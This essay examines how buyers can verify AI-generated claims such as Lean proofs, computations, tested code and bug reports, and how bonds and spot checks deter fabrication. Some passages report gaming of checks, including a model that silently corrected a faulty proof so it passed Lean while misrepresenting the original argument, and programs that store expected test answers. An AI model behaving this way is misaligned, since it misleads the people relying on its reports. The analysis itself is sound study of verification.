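Suppose a buyer pays for any program that passes a test suite (a set of inputs with expected outputs), and the suite catches 95 per cent of wrong programs. One seller makes one honest attempt at each task and gets 60 per cent right. About 3 per cent of the programs that pass are then wrong, which many buyers could accept.

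A second seller can't do the tasks but generates hundreds of wrong programs, each with an independent one in twenty chance of passing the suite. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent after 20 attempts at a task and 99 per cent after 100, and every program this seller gets paid for is wrong. The buyer could predict very little about how the suite would perform under attack from its error rate on honest work.

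A fast, free check makes this attack easier because it allows more attempts. Charging a fee for each submission helps. If the fee is more than a twentieth of the price, random attempts lose money on average, while the honest seller can still make a profit.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Buying AI output in bulk is most attractive when checking a claim is easier than producing it. Factoring is the standard example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that some questions in NP are far harder to answer than to check, though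 this is unproven.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) builds on this asymmetry and proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five conditions make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, so a check that meets these conditions lets a model learn from many attempts.

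Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would have struggled to become popular. The law also implies a problem for buyers: if models learn whatever a check rewards, they will learn to exploit its mistakes. A check that tracks quality closely on ordinary work can stop doing so once a model has trained against it.

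The argument from NP has a similar selection problem. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. For some questions, checking an answer is harder than producing one. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

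A buyer doesn't have to accept every program. She can send back any program that arrives without a proof that it stops, and the seller of "hello" can easily supply one. This restores much of the original hope, but it means rejecting some true claims, and it works only where the seller has a certificate to give.

The certificate for a security hole is the input that triggers it. Claims that nothing is wrong are much harder to check, because they may have no short certificate. The claim that a program has no hole, for example, covers every possible input. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need 585 years to test them all. There may be a shortcut for a particular program, especially if the programmer wrote it with a safety proof in mind, but most complexity theorists doubt that claims of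 this form always have short certificates, even for programs with inputs of limited length.

When an AI system might have deliberately hidden a flaw in a program, a reviewer has to check the whole program, because a single flaw could be anywhere. But if a second system finds the flaw, it can prove the flaw exists by running the program once. A buyer can therefore pay for attacks on the code with some confidence, even if she can't pay for an assurance that the code is safe.

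Many ordinary claims have no certificate of either kind. Wei's examples are an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes several years to test. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that science used to rely on the effort of writing a plausible paper to keep bad ones out. AI has removed most of that effort without a similar reduction in the work of checking, which each reader who wants to be sure of a paper has to repeat.

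Ma attributes much of the effort of checking a paper to its prose. An author has a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind and flattens it into a text that reads well. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the network before testing any part of it. Automated reviewers have the same trouble, and on recent benchmarks they miss a large share of the significant errors in manuscripts. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a "blueprint" that reviewers can inspect piece by piece. So far this is a prototype, and someone still has to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

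### The cheap classes

Four classes of claim do much better than prose on most of these measures:

| Claim | Oracle | Cost of one check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean's kernel | Usually minutes of computing, once the proof is in Lean | Whether the formal statement means what the buyer thinks it means |
| Computation | A program that tests a certificate, or a second run | Often under a second for a certificate; as much as the original for a second run | Whether it was the right computation for the question |
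| Code with tests | The test suite | Seconds or minutes, plus the labour of writing the tests | Every input and requirement without a test |
| Short-dated event | An official record | Almost nothing after publication | Whether the record measures what the claim was about |

### What Lean's kernel checks

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians soon began to use it for proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel, a small section of Lean's code, applies the basic rules of logic to work out the type of the object it receives. If that type matches the statement, the kernel accepts the proof. It doesn't matter if a language model guessed at every line, because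 the kernel will reject a bad guess.

The buyer has to check that the seller hasn't used Lean's "sorry" keyword to leave a step unproved, or added the theorem itself as an axiom, which Lean also allows. Software can easily detect both tricks by listing every axiom that the proof depends on.

The kernel may also have a bug, as Lean's has had. Versions of it exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, so a buyer can guard against this by checking a proof with more than one.

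With these precautions, the kernel can check proofs that no person could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

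The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended claim. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A formal version might state that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* greater than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out the words "greater than *N*", the statement has a one-line proof, because *p* = 3 works for every *N*. The kernel will correctly accept that proof, because the statement as typed is true, even though it is no longer the twin prime conjecture.

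Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in a few lines with standard definitions, but other claims need far more interpretation. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The formalisation was about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that it matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't need to because there was a formal proof.

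OpenAI had also described the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with million-dollar prizes. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls this extremely misleading in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official problem statement excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory, and Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, still calls the proof a very important milestone. This disagreement is about whether the theorem is the one the prize requires, which the kernel can't check. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessment of the pure Yang–Mills material as mainly a check that the code agrees with the written claims.

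### When the formal proof and the paper differ

A formal proof sold with a written paper need not confirm the paper, though the buyer may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One of their examples, from school algebra, is the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

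A user gave this faulty argument to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that would pass the checker. Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The proof passed, but Astra hadn't done the task, because a faithful translation of a faulty argument can't pass. Someone who saw only the successful check might conclude that the original argument was sound. One exchange doesn't show how often models do this, but a developer who rewards a model for code that passes rewards this behaviour.

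The paper also examines a much larger case, the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Finding the solution took OpenAI's model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. One lemma in the written proof controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The code also bounds a pressure term by a different argument, and its bound includes a quantity that the written proof's bound doesn't.

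Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A difference between the proofs doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives has no machine check of it and must read the argument as carefully as any other.

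Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether a program stops. This rules out an automatic oracle that works for all texts, but an expert can still compare one paper with one formal proof, and better tools could make that easier. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, suggests organising formal proofs so that each declaration corresponds to a lemma or step in a detailed written version. Even then, a person has to judge whether the corresponding pieces mean the same thing.

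For a market, the simplest remedy is to make the Lean statement itself the claim. The buyer reads the statement before offering money and pays only for a proof of it. This moves the expert's work to the start, and one reading is enough for every proof submitted.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A large test of all this began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related mathematical results, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to $100 to $1,000. If a specialist charging $100 an hour needs a 40-hour week to check such a result, checking it costs $4,000, or 4 to 40 times as much as producing it.

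OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 156 of the 372 results (42 per cent). Checking the logic of these proofs takes very little effort, but as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 216 or so results depended on human readers from the start. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that its solutions to about ten research-level problems were hard to confirm without expert review.

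The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, or fix a citation.

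Accounts differ about who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A faithful formalisation would have exposed the wrong sign before publication.

Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4 per cent, but this isn't an error rate, because readers chose papers in their own fields and most of the release had not been read closely when OpenAI made those corrections. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

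Selecting results from many attempts can also raise the share that are wrong. The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in a hundred, and OpenAI's review caught none of them, the release would contain about 40 wrong results, more than a tenth of the total. Lean proofs are immune to this effect, apart from errors in their statements, because trying more problems doesn't make the kernel more likely to accept a bad proof. For the other results, a buyer would want to know how many attempts failed and how OpenAI chose what to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve.

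By the end of November, outsiders had checked only part of the release. Sutherland expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried most about the proofs without a Lean version. His view seems fair given the evidence so far, but it is one expert's expectation, and nobody has reported a systematic audit.

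Some papers are hard to check because experts can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said a journal editor would have binned it. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), one of the October proofs affected the work of a number theorist in London, who doubted weeks later whether anyone understood it. A buyer can still rely on the theorem if such a proof has passed the kernel, but an unreadable proof with no formal version has no oracle.

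A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, which cost about $2,000 in total to find, according to its statement in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Scientific American reports that experts who read the proofs thought two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without proper citation. A buyer who wants originality needs a separate check that includes a literature search.

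Occasionally a formal proof establishes more than the seller claimed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that in December, researchers outside OpenAI noticed that one of its model's proofs about Boolean circuits, a simple model of computation, also solved a harder problem than the intended one. The kernel could not detect this because it only checks a proof against the statement that comes with it.

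### Computations with a certificate

Many problems in practical computing resemble the factoring example in having answers that are easy to check, and for some of them the check can also prove that no better answer exists. Suppose a workshop earns 3 dollars on each chair and 2 dollars on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, and at most three of them can be chairs. A program claims that the best possible profit is 11 dollars a day, from three chairs and one stool.

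The buyer doesn't have to try every plan. If *x* is the number of chairs and *y* the number of stools, then *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* ≤ 3. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11. The left-hand side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 11. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 2 and 1. Planning problems with thousands of variables have the same kind of certificate, as long as the quantities can be fractional and the profit and limits are linear. If the workshop can make only whole items, a short certificate may not exist.

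Some other computations can be checked quickly using random numbers. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers by the usual method takes about a trillion multiplications. To check the answer, the buyer picks a random list of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the claimed answer. She then multiplies the same list by the two original tables in turn and compares the results. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh lists take about 0.6 per cent of the original work, and a wrong answer passes all of them less than once in a million times.

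This check misses little and is hard to game, but only if the buyer picks the lists after receiving the answer. A seller who knew the lists in advance could construct a wrong answer that passed every round. Many other checks are also much harder to game when the seller can't see the questions in advance.

Where no such method exists, the buyer can run the computation again. This takes as much work as the original run, as Wei notes is true of checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers. A second run on the same machine with the same software will repeat any bug. It also confirms only that the program produces the stated result. If the paper describes one method and the code uses another, which Ma lists among the faults of AI-generated research, the second run will still give the same result as the first. For very long computations, two parties who disagree can save most of the work by narrowing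 the dispute to a single step.

The seller can also attach a cryptographic proof that the computation ran correctly, which the buyer can check without running the computation again. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the seller can keep the inputs secret too. Producing the proof usually takes the seller far more computing than the original task. The program that checks the proof, called the verifier, can contain errors, so Firsov and Livshits argue in *The Ouroboros of ZK* for formally verifying it. This reduces the code a buyer has to trust, but somebody still has to specify correctly what the verifier should do.

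### Code with tests, and answers with a key

Tests and answer keys make claims easy to check because someone has already done the hard part. Wei points out that reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but with good enough test cases anyone can check a solution quickly. The quality of the check depends on the person who wrote the tests. Keles suggests that two people would rarely write the same tests for the same system, because each has to choose which facts about it to state.

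Suppose a buyer wants a program that identifies leap years, and tests each candidate on 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year passes, although it is wrong about 2100. A program that stores the three expected answers also passes, but it is useless for any other year. If a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, the model gets the same reward for either program as for a correct one, and the stored answers may be the easiest to find.

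If the buyer secretly draws test years at random between 2001 and 2400, the program that stores three answers will fail almost at once. The divisible-by-four rule, an honest mistake, is harder to catch because it is wrong in only three of those 400 years. Twenty random tests would miss the error 86 per cent of the time, whereas a tester who knows the calendar would try 2100 straight away. Good tests therefore need expertise as well as secrecy, and the expertise can cost as much as writing the program.

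Tests can also reject correct work. A test might accept only "TRUE" even though the instructions don't require capitals, so a program that prints "true" fails. This gives later sellers a reason to study the tests more closely than the instructions.

When an answer key contains errors, a buyer who pays by score may pay more for a less accurate solver. Suppose 10 of a key's 100 answers are wrong. A solver that is always right scores 90. A solver that scores 97 must have reproduced at least seven of the wrong answers, perhaps because the key had leaked into its training data. One way to find errors in the key is to look at questions where several strong solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key's, although solvers with similar training may share the same mistake.

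The key may also be accurate about something slightly different from the claim. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The evidence that they were unsolved was that a website listed them as open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, and a market that paid for references would have been right to reward it. But if a market for new mathematics had used Bloom's list as its oracle, it would have paid for ten solutions that were already published.

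### Events with an official record

Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* contrasts whether it will rain in a city tomorrow with whether a person will feel discouraged tomorrow. People can insure against rain or bet on it because a court can find out whether it rained and enforce the contract. Nobody can write a workable contract on whether someone feels discouraged. Some public body usually records events like rain for its own reasons, so a market can use those records as its oracle with almost no extra work. The market only has to wait for the event to happen and the record to be published.

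How much a check misses depends on the claim's wording. If a claim about rain in a city is checked against the official gauge at the airport, rain that falls only on the other side of the city doesn't count. Economic figures can also change after publication. A first estimate might show that employers added 112,000 jobs in June and a later one might reduce this to 94,000, so a claim that they added more than 100,000 would be judged true in July and false in September.

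A careful contract names the rain gauge or data release that will settle it. This removes ambiguity for traders by narrowing the claim to what the airport's gauge records, but it does little for someone deciding whether to cancel a concert across town. Records vary just as much in how well they resist manipulation. Nobody is likely to fake a national rainfall record for a small bet, but the Bitcoin snapshots and the edited war map were also quick and easy to check, and they proved vulnerable.

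AI systems could also flood such a market with true but worthless claims, such as that Cairo will be warmer than 5 degrees at noon tomorrow. A buyer who pays a flat fee for every correct claim would have to pay for them all. A market scoring rule handles this better because it pays for changing the price. If the Cairo claim opens at 0.998 and *b* is 100 dollars, a trader who moves the price to 0.999 earns ten cents when the claim comes true.

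## How much checking honesty requires when checks are costly

Checking most claims costs far more than checking the temperature in Cairo. Having a specialist spend a week on one of OpenAI's October manuscripts costs about 4,000 dollars, so a buyer with hundreds of them will leave most unchecked. She can still discourage fabrication by checking a random sample and taking money from sellers whose claims fail.

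### The spot-check condition

Suppose a seller deposits a bond of *L* dollars with each claim. Unless a check goes against the claim, the seller gets the bond back and earns *g*. The buyer checks each claim with probability *p*, and a check exposes a fabricated claim with probability *d*. A fabrication therefore fails with probability *pd*, and its average profit is

(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdL*.

This is zero or less when

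*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a price of 100 dollars, a bond of 900 dollars and checks that expose nine fabrications in ten, *pd* has to be at least 0.1, so the buyer must check about 11 per cent of claims. If a check costs 200 dollars, that comes to 22 dollars per claim. Smaller bonds need much more checking:

| Bond | Share of claims to check | Checking cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | 11% | $22 |
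| $400 | 22% | $44 |
| $100 | 56% | $111 |
| $12 | 99% | $198 |

Without a bond, no amount of checking is enough to deter fabrication. Even if the buyer checked every claim, one fabrication in ten would get through, and the fabricator would lose nothing on the nine that were caught.

The formula assumes a seller who can't do the real work. A seller who could do it for 60 dollars would give up a profit of 40 dollars by cheating, and checking 7 per cent of claims would keep that seller honest. But anyone can now ask a language model for a plausible proof, so a buyer should probably plan for sellers who can't do the work.

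A single lie can also earn more than the price of one sale. If the same false description sells 50 copies at 100 dollars each, *g* is 5,000 dollars, and with a 900-dollar bond the buyer would have to check 94 per cent of descriptions. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, deal with this by adjusting the seller's payment on every sale. In their market, sellers offer language models they have trained to write in a particular style. The platform tests each model on hidden prompts and uses a proper scoring rule to compare the result with the seller's description. Honesty is then the seller's best policy exactly when a false description earns no more from extra sales than it loses through a lower score. In simulations, the average error in sellers' descriptions was 0.015, compared with 0.147 when the platform ran the tests but paid a flat price. The simulated market lasts one round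 and leaves out bonds, random audits and reputation.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, find the same fraction for a home exam that students mark themselves. The teacher can retest some of them, and the penalty for cheating is limited. If retests always reveal the real mark, the probability of retesting a student who reports *t* has to be *t* / (*t* + penalty).

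She can retest fewer students if she gives everyone a minimum mark without a retest, because cheating then gains them less. If the minimum is 20 and the only penalty for cheating is losing the mark, a student who reports 100 needs a retest 80 per cent of the time instead of always. Meir and colleagues prove that this is the best possible trade-off between retests and inflated marks among schemes that make honesty every student's best policy and leave no honest student worse off. With the distribution of marks in the SAT, an American admissions test, retesting 20 per cent of students would keep average inflation below 5 per cent of the grade.

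Unlike a class with a fixed number of students, a market can attract more sellers, so a buyer who paid 20 dollars for every unchecked claim would soon receive as many as she could pay for.

### What the checks cost honest sellers

Checks also reject some true claims. Let *e* be the chance that a check wrongly rejects an honest claim, which costs the seller both the price and the bond. The average loss per claim is *pe*(*g* + *L*). At the lowest checking rate that deters fabrication, *p*(*g* + *L*) equals *g*/*d*, so the loss is

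*eg* / *d*.

With *e* at 5 per cent, an honest seller loses an average of 5.56 dollars on a 100-dollar claim, whatever the size of the bond. With a 900-dollar bond, she loses 1,000 dollars about once in 180 claims, and with a 100-dollar bond she loses 200 dollars about once in 36. The buyer can change the size and frequency of these losses by changing the bond, but only more accurate checks reduce the average. If *e* is 20 per cent, the average loss rises to 22 dollars, and a seller who makes 20 dollars on each honest claim before these losses will leave the market, while fabricators, who break even, have no such reason to leave.

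A large bond also shuts out people who don't have the money. A seller with 50 claims awaiting a verdict needs 45,000 dollars in deposits. If verdicts take two months and the money could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, each bond costs 7.50 dollars in lost interest, which is more than the average loss from wrongful rejections.

The buyer could instead use the seller's unpaid earnings as the bond. She might hold back the 5,000 dollars due on a batch of 50 claims and pay nothing if any check fails. At the 11 per cent checking rate, an entirely fabricated batch passes about once in 200 times, so it earns 26 dollars on average, or about 50 cents a claim. A submission fee of one dollar a claim would make such batches unprofitable.

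With *e* at 5 per cent, honest sellers would lose everything on 24 per cent of their batches under this arrangement. Forgiving one failed check per batch reduces that to 3 per cent, but a wholly fabricated batch would then get through about 3 per cent of the time and earn roughly 170 dollars on average. A second opinion on every rejected claim would probably work better, since the buyer would pay for it only when a check had failed.

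### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

If the buyer pays reviewers to judge the claims, she has to make sure that they read them. She can compare a random share of their verdicts with those of a trusted expert. To use the remaining verdicts as well, she could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other on those, which is the basic idea of peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that adding these payments can increase the number of expert checks she needs.

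In an invented example, half of a set of proofs are correct, and reading one carefully takes a reviewer two dollars' worth of effort. Reviewers who do so judge the proof correctly 90 per cent of the time. They can also see without effort whether a file has an odd or even number of pages, which is unrelated to whether the proof is correct.

In the simple scheme, a reviewer gets $10 for matching the expert on a checked proof and a flat fee for each unchecked one. On a checked proof, careful reading earns $9 on average and guessing from the page count earns $5. Careful reading takes $2 worth of effort per proof, so the buyer must check at least half of the verdicts for the $4 advantage to cover it. Careful reading is then the best policy whatever the other reviewers do.

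The combined scheme replaces the flat fee with ten dollars for matching another reviewer. If everyone else reads carefully, a reviewer who switches to page counts loses money even without expert checks. Peer prediction is attractive because this honest equilibrium needs no checks. But reviewers who all go by the page count also always agree, without the effort of reading. The buyer has to check 66 per cent of verdicts to make reviewers better off all reading honestly than all using page counts. If they already use page counts, she has to check 78 per cent before any one of them would gain by starting to read, because a careful reader would stop matching the others.

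Gao and colleagues prove that the simple scheme never needs more checks than the combined one, provided that the lazy equilibrium exists and gives higher rewards when effort is free and nothing is checked. They show that this holds, under mild assumptions, for every peer-prediction method they knew of that doesn't require knowing in advance how verdicts are distributed. Some of the researchers had already used the simple scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

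Their comparison counts only expert checks. The rewards are grades or points, which cost the organiser nothing. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much money it takes to make workers try hard when the buyer can't fine them. In their simulations, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with five workers on each item, and higher-ranked workers earned more. At a moderately high level of effort, ranking workers by how often they agreed with each other motivated them better than checking 60 per cent of the items against the truth.

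The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues assume that workers report honestly and already make the same effort, and then ask whether one of them would gain by making slightly less. They don't consider the case where all workers base their reports on the page count. Human workers who never meet may have trouble settling on such a shortcut. Copies of one language model would converge on one much more easily, since they tend to respond to the same superficial features of a text, so Gao and colleagues' warning seems more relevant to AI reviewers.

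### An equilibrium with no checks

Meir and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the threat of checks keeps everyone honest, so the buyer never has to check. They call it the histogram mechanism, after the chart that shows how many items fall at each level. In a class of ten, say three students deserve 90 points, four deserve 70 and three deserve 50. The teacher knows these totals but doesn't know which students deserve which score.

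She counts how many students reported each level, finds the highest level with too many reports, and retests everyone who reported it. If no level has too many, she retests nobody. Students who aren't retested get the mark they reported plus a small bonus. She marks retested students with a proper scoring rule. On average, it gives honest students almost exactly the mark they deserve plus the bonus, and dishonest students slightly less.

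If a student who deserves 70 reports 90, there are four reports of 90, and she is certain to be retested. The students who deserve 90 will still report it, because reporting a lower mark would only hurt them. She therefore does better by telling the truth. The same argument applies to a student who deserves 50 and reports 70. Whenever some students exaggerate, more students report the highest exaggerated mark than deserve it, so at least one of them would gain by being honest. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which everyone tells the truth and the teacher retests nobody.

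This result depends on strong assumptions. The teacher must know the exact number of students at every level, and the gap between levels must be larger than the bonus. She must be able to retest a whole level at once, though she never expects to do it. Retests can be noisy but must be right on average. Each student must act alone and expect the others to behave sensibly. For example, if a student who deserves 90 reports 70 by mistake, one who deserves 70 can take the empty place at 90 without a retest.

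The penalty for lying is also very small. With a bonus of ten points, a student who deserves 70 and reports 90 loses about 1.3 points on average if the teacher retests her and gains 20 points if the teacher doesn't. She can expect to gain by lying if she thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the teacher has counted one student too many at that level.

Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and consider exact totals unlikely. In a market for AI-generated claims, the buyer would have to know exactly how many of the claims on offer were true. Nobody knows that number for OpenAI's 372 results. Since one extra claim makes the buyer check every claim at that level, a rival could also impose a large bill on her by submitting a single fake claim.

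### Who checks the checker

Every scheme so far assumes that the checker carries out each check the buyer orders. But a checker who gets 200 dollars per claim can write "no fault found" without opening the file, and will usually be right if most claims are honest.

The buyer could pay the checker only for finding faults, using the bond that a dishonest seller forfeits. If a check costs 200 dollars, the bond is 900 dollars and *d* is 0.9, a check pays for itself only if at least 25 per cent of claims are fabrications. If checking pushes fabrication below that level, checkers stop working, sellers notice, and fabrication rises again. Even if a check costs only 20 dollars, the market settles at around 2.5 per cent fabrications.

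In 2015, Loi Luu and several co-authors described a version of this problem, which they called the verifier's dilemma. They were studying Ethereum, a blockchain on which computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions. Miners earned rewards for their own blocks but nothing for checking the computations in other miners' blocks. Checking a long computation delayed a miner's work on its next block. A miner that skipped the check risked building on an invalid block, but if most blocks were valid, it could expect to earn more by skipping.

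In 2017, Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwiessner proposed TrueBit, a system for running large computations outside a blockchain that pays checkers to find planted errors. Occasionally and at random, the system requires the computer doing the work to submit a wrong answer, and whoever reports the error wins a large jackpot. Checkers can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, so they have a reason to examine all of them, even if nobody ever cheats.

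A buyer of claims could do the same. With a jackpot of 10,000 dollars, a 200-dollar check is worth doing if 2.2 per cent of the claims are plants. Planting errors ensures that the money goes to people who do the work, but it doesn't make checking any cheaper, because the average payout per careful check is still 200 dollars. It also gives the buyer an estimate of *d*. If checkers find 45 of 50 plants, they probably expose about nine in ten fabrications of that kind.

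The false claims that a buyer plants for checkers to find have to look like real fabrications. This is easy for computations, where any wrong number will do. A convincing false proof takes more skill to write, and the buyer has to be certain that it is false. Checkers will also get good at finding the kinds of error the buyer plants, and may miss others.

A fabricator could also bribe a checker. If her claim is about to fail, she stands to lose a 900-dollar bond and a 100-dollar payment, so she would pay up to 1,000 dollars for the checker's silence. If the checker's reward for reporting her is the 900-dollar bond, a bribe of 950 dollars leaves them both better off. A reward above 1,000 dollars would prevent this, but then the fabricator could report herself from a second account and collect more than she forfeits. A buyer can avoid both problems by choosing checkers at random and keeping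 their names secret, so that a seller doesn't know whom to bribe or how to become the checker of her own claim.

### When claims are nearly free to submit

AI changes the spot-check condition by removing the cost of making things up. If a plausible fake once took 50 dollars' worth of work, its maker had only 50 dollars to gain from a 100-dollar payment, and checking 5.6 per cent of claims was enough. If the fake is free to make, the required rate doubles to 11 per cent. If the number of submissions also rises tenfold, the buyer must make twenty times as many checks.

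Easy submission also encourages guessing. At the minimum checking rate, a false claim earns nothing on average, so a claim with a 5 per cent chance of being true earns an average of 5 dollars. Few people would write a report by hand for that, but a program can submit thousands. To discourage every claim that is more likely false than true, the buyer has to check 22 per cent of claims instead of 11 per cent.

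Bug bounties usually have no bond. The software's maintainers examine every report before paying, so a false report takes up their time, while its author loses almost nothing. For example, Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, closed its paid programme at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*). In its notice, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours that January, and none described a real vulnerability.

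Some AI-assisted reports were good even then. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, cites a Swedish news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. By spring, the bad ones had largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, describes receiving more and better reports after curl returned in March to HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, back to the earlier level, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

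Removing the money may partly explain why the fabrications stopped, but the models were also improving quickly, and nobody ran a comparison that could separate the two effects. Some poor reports kept coming without any reward. In mid-August the project banned a researcher whose AI, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, seemed to have grossly misled him.

The better reports were a heavier burden than the fakes. Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 of them on one day in May, as many as it used to get in two months. Willison (2026) quotes him later that month as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that most were long and detailed. If assessing a report takes three hours and 15 per cent are real, confirming each vulnerability takes an average of 20 hours before anyone starts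 to fix it.

The maintainers then stopped taking reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog the maintainers feared did not arrive. In the first week after reopening they received seven reports, one of which described a real, low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

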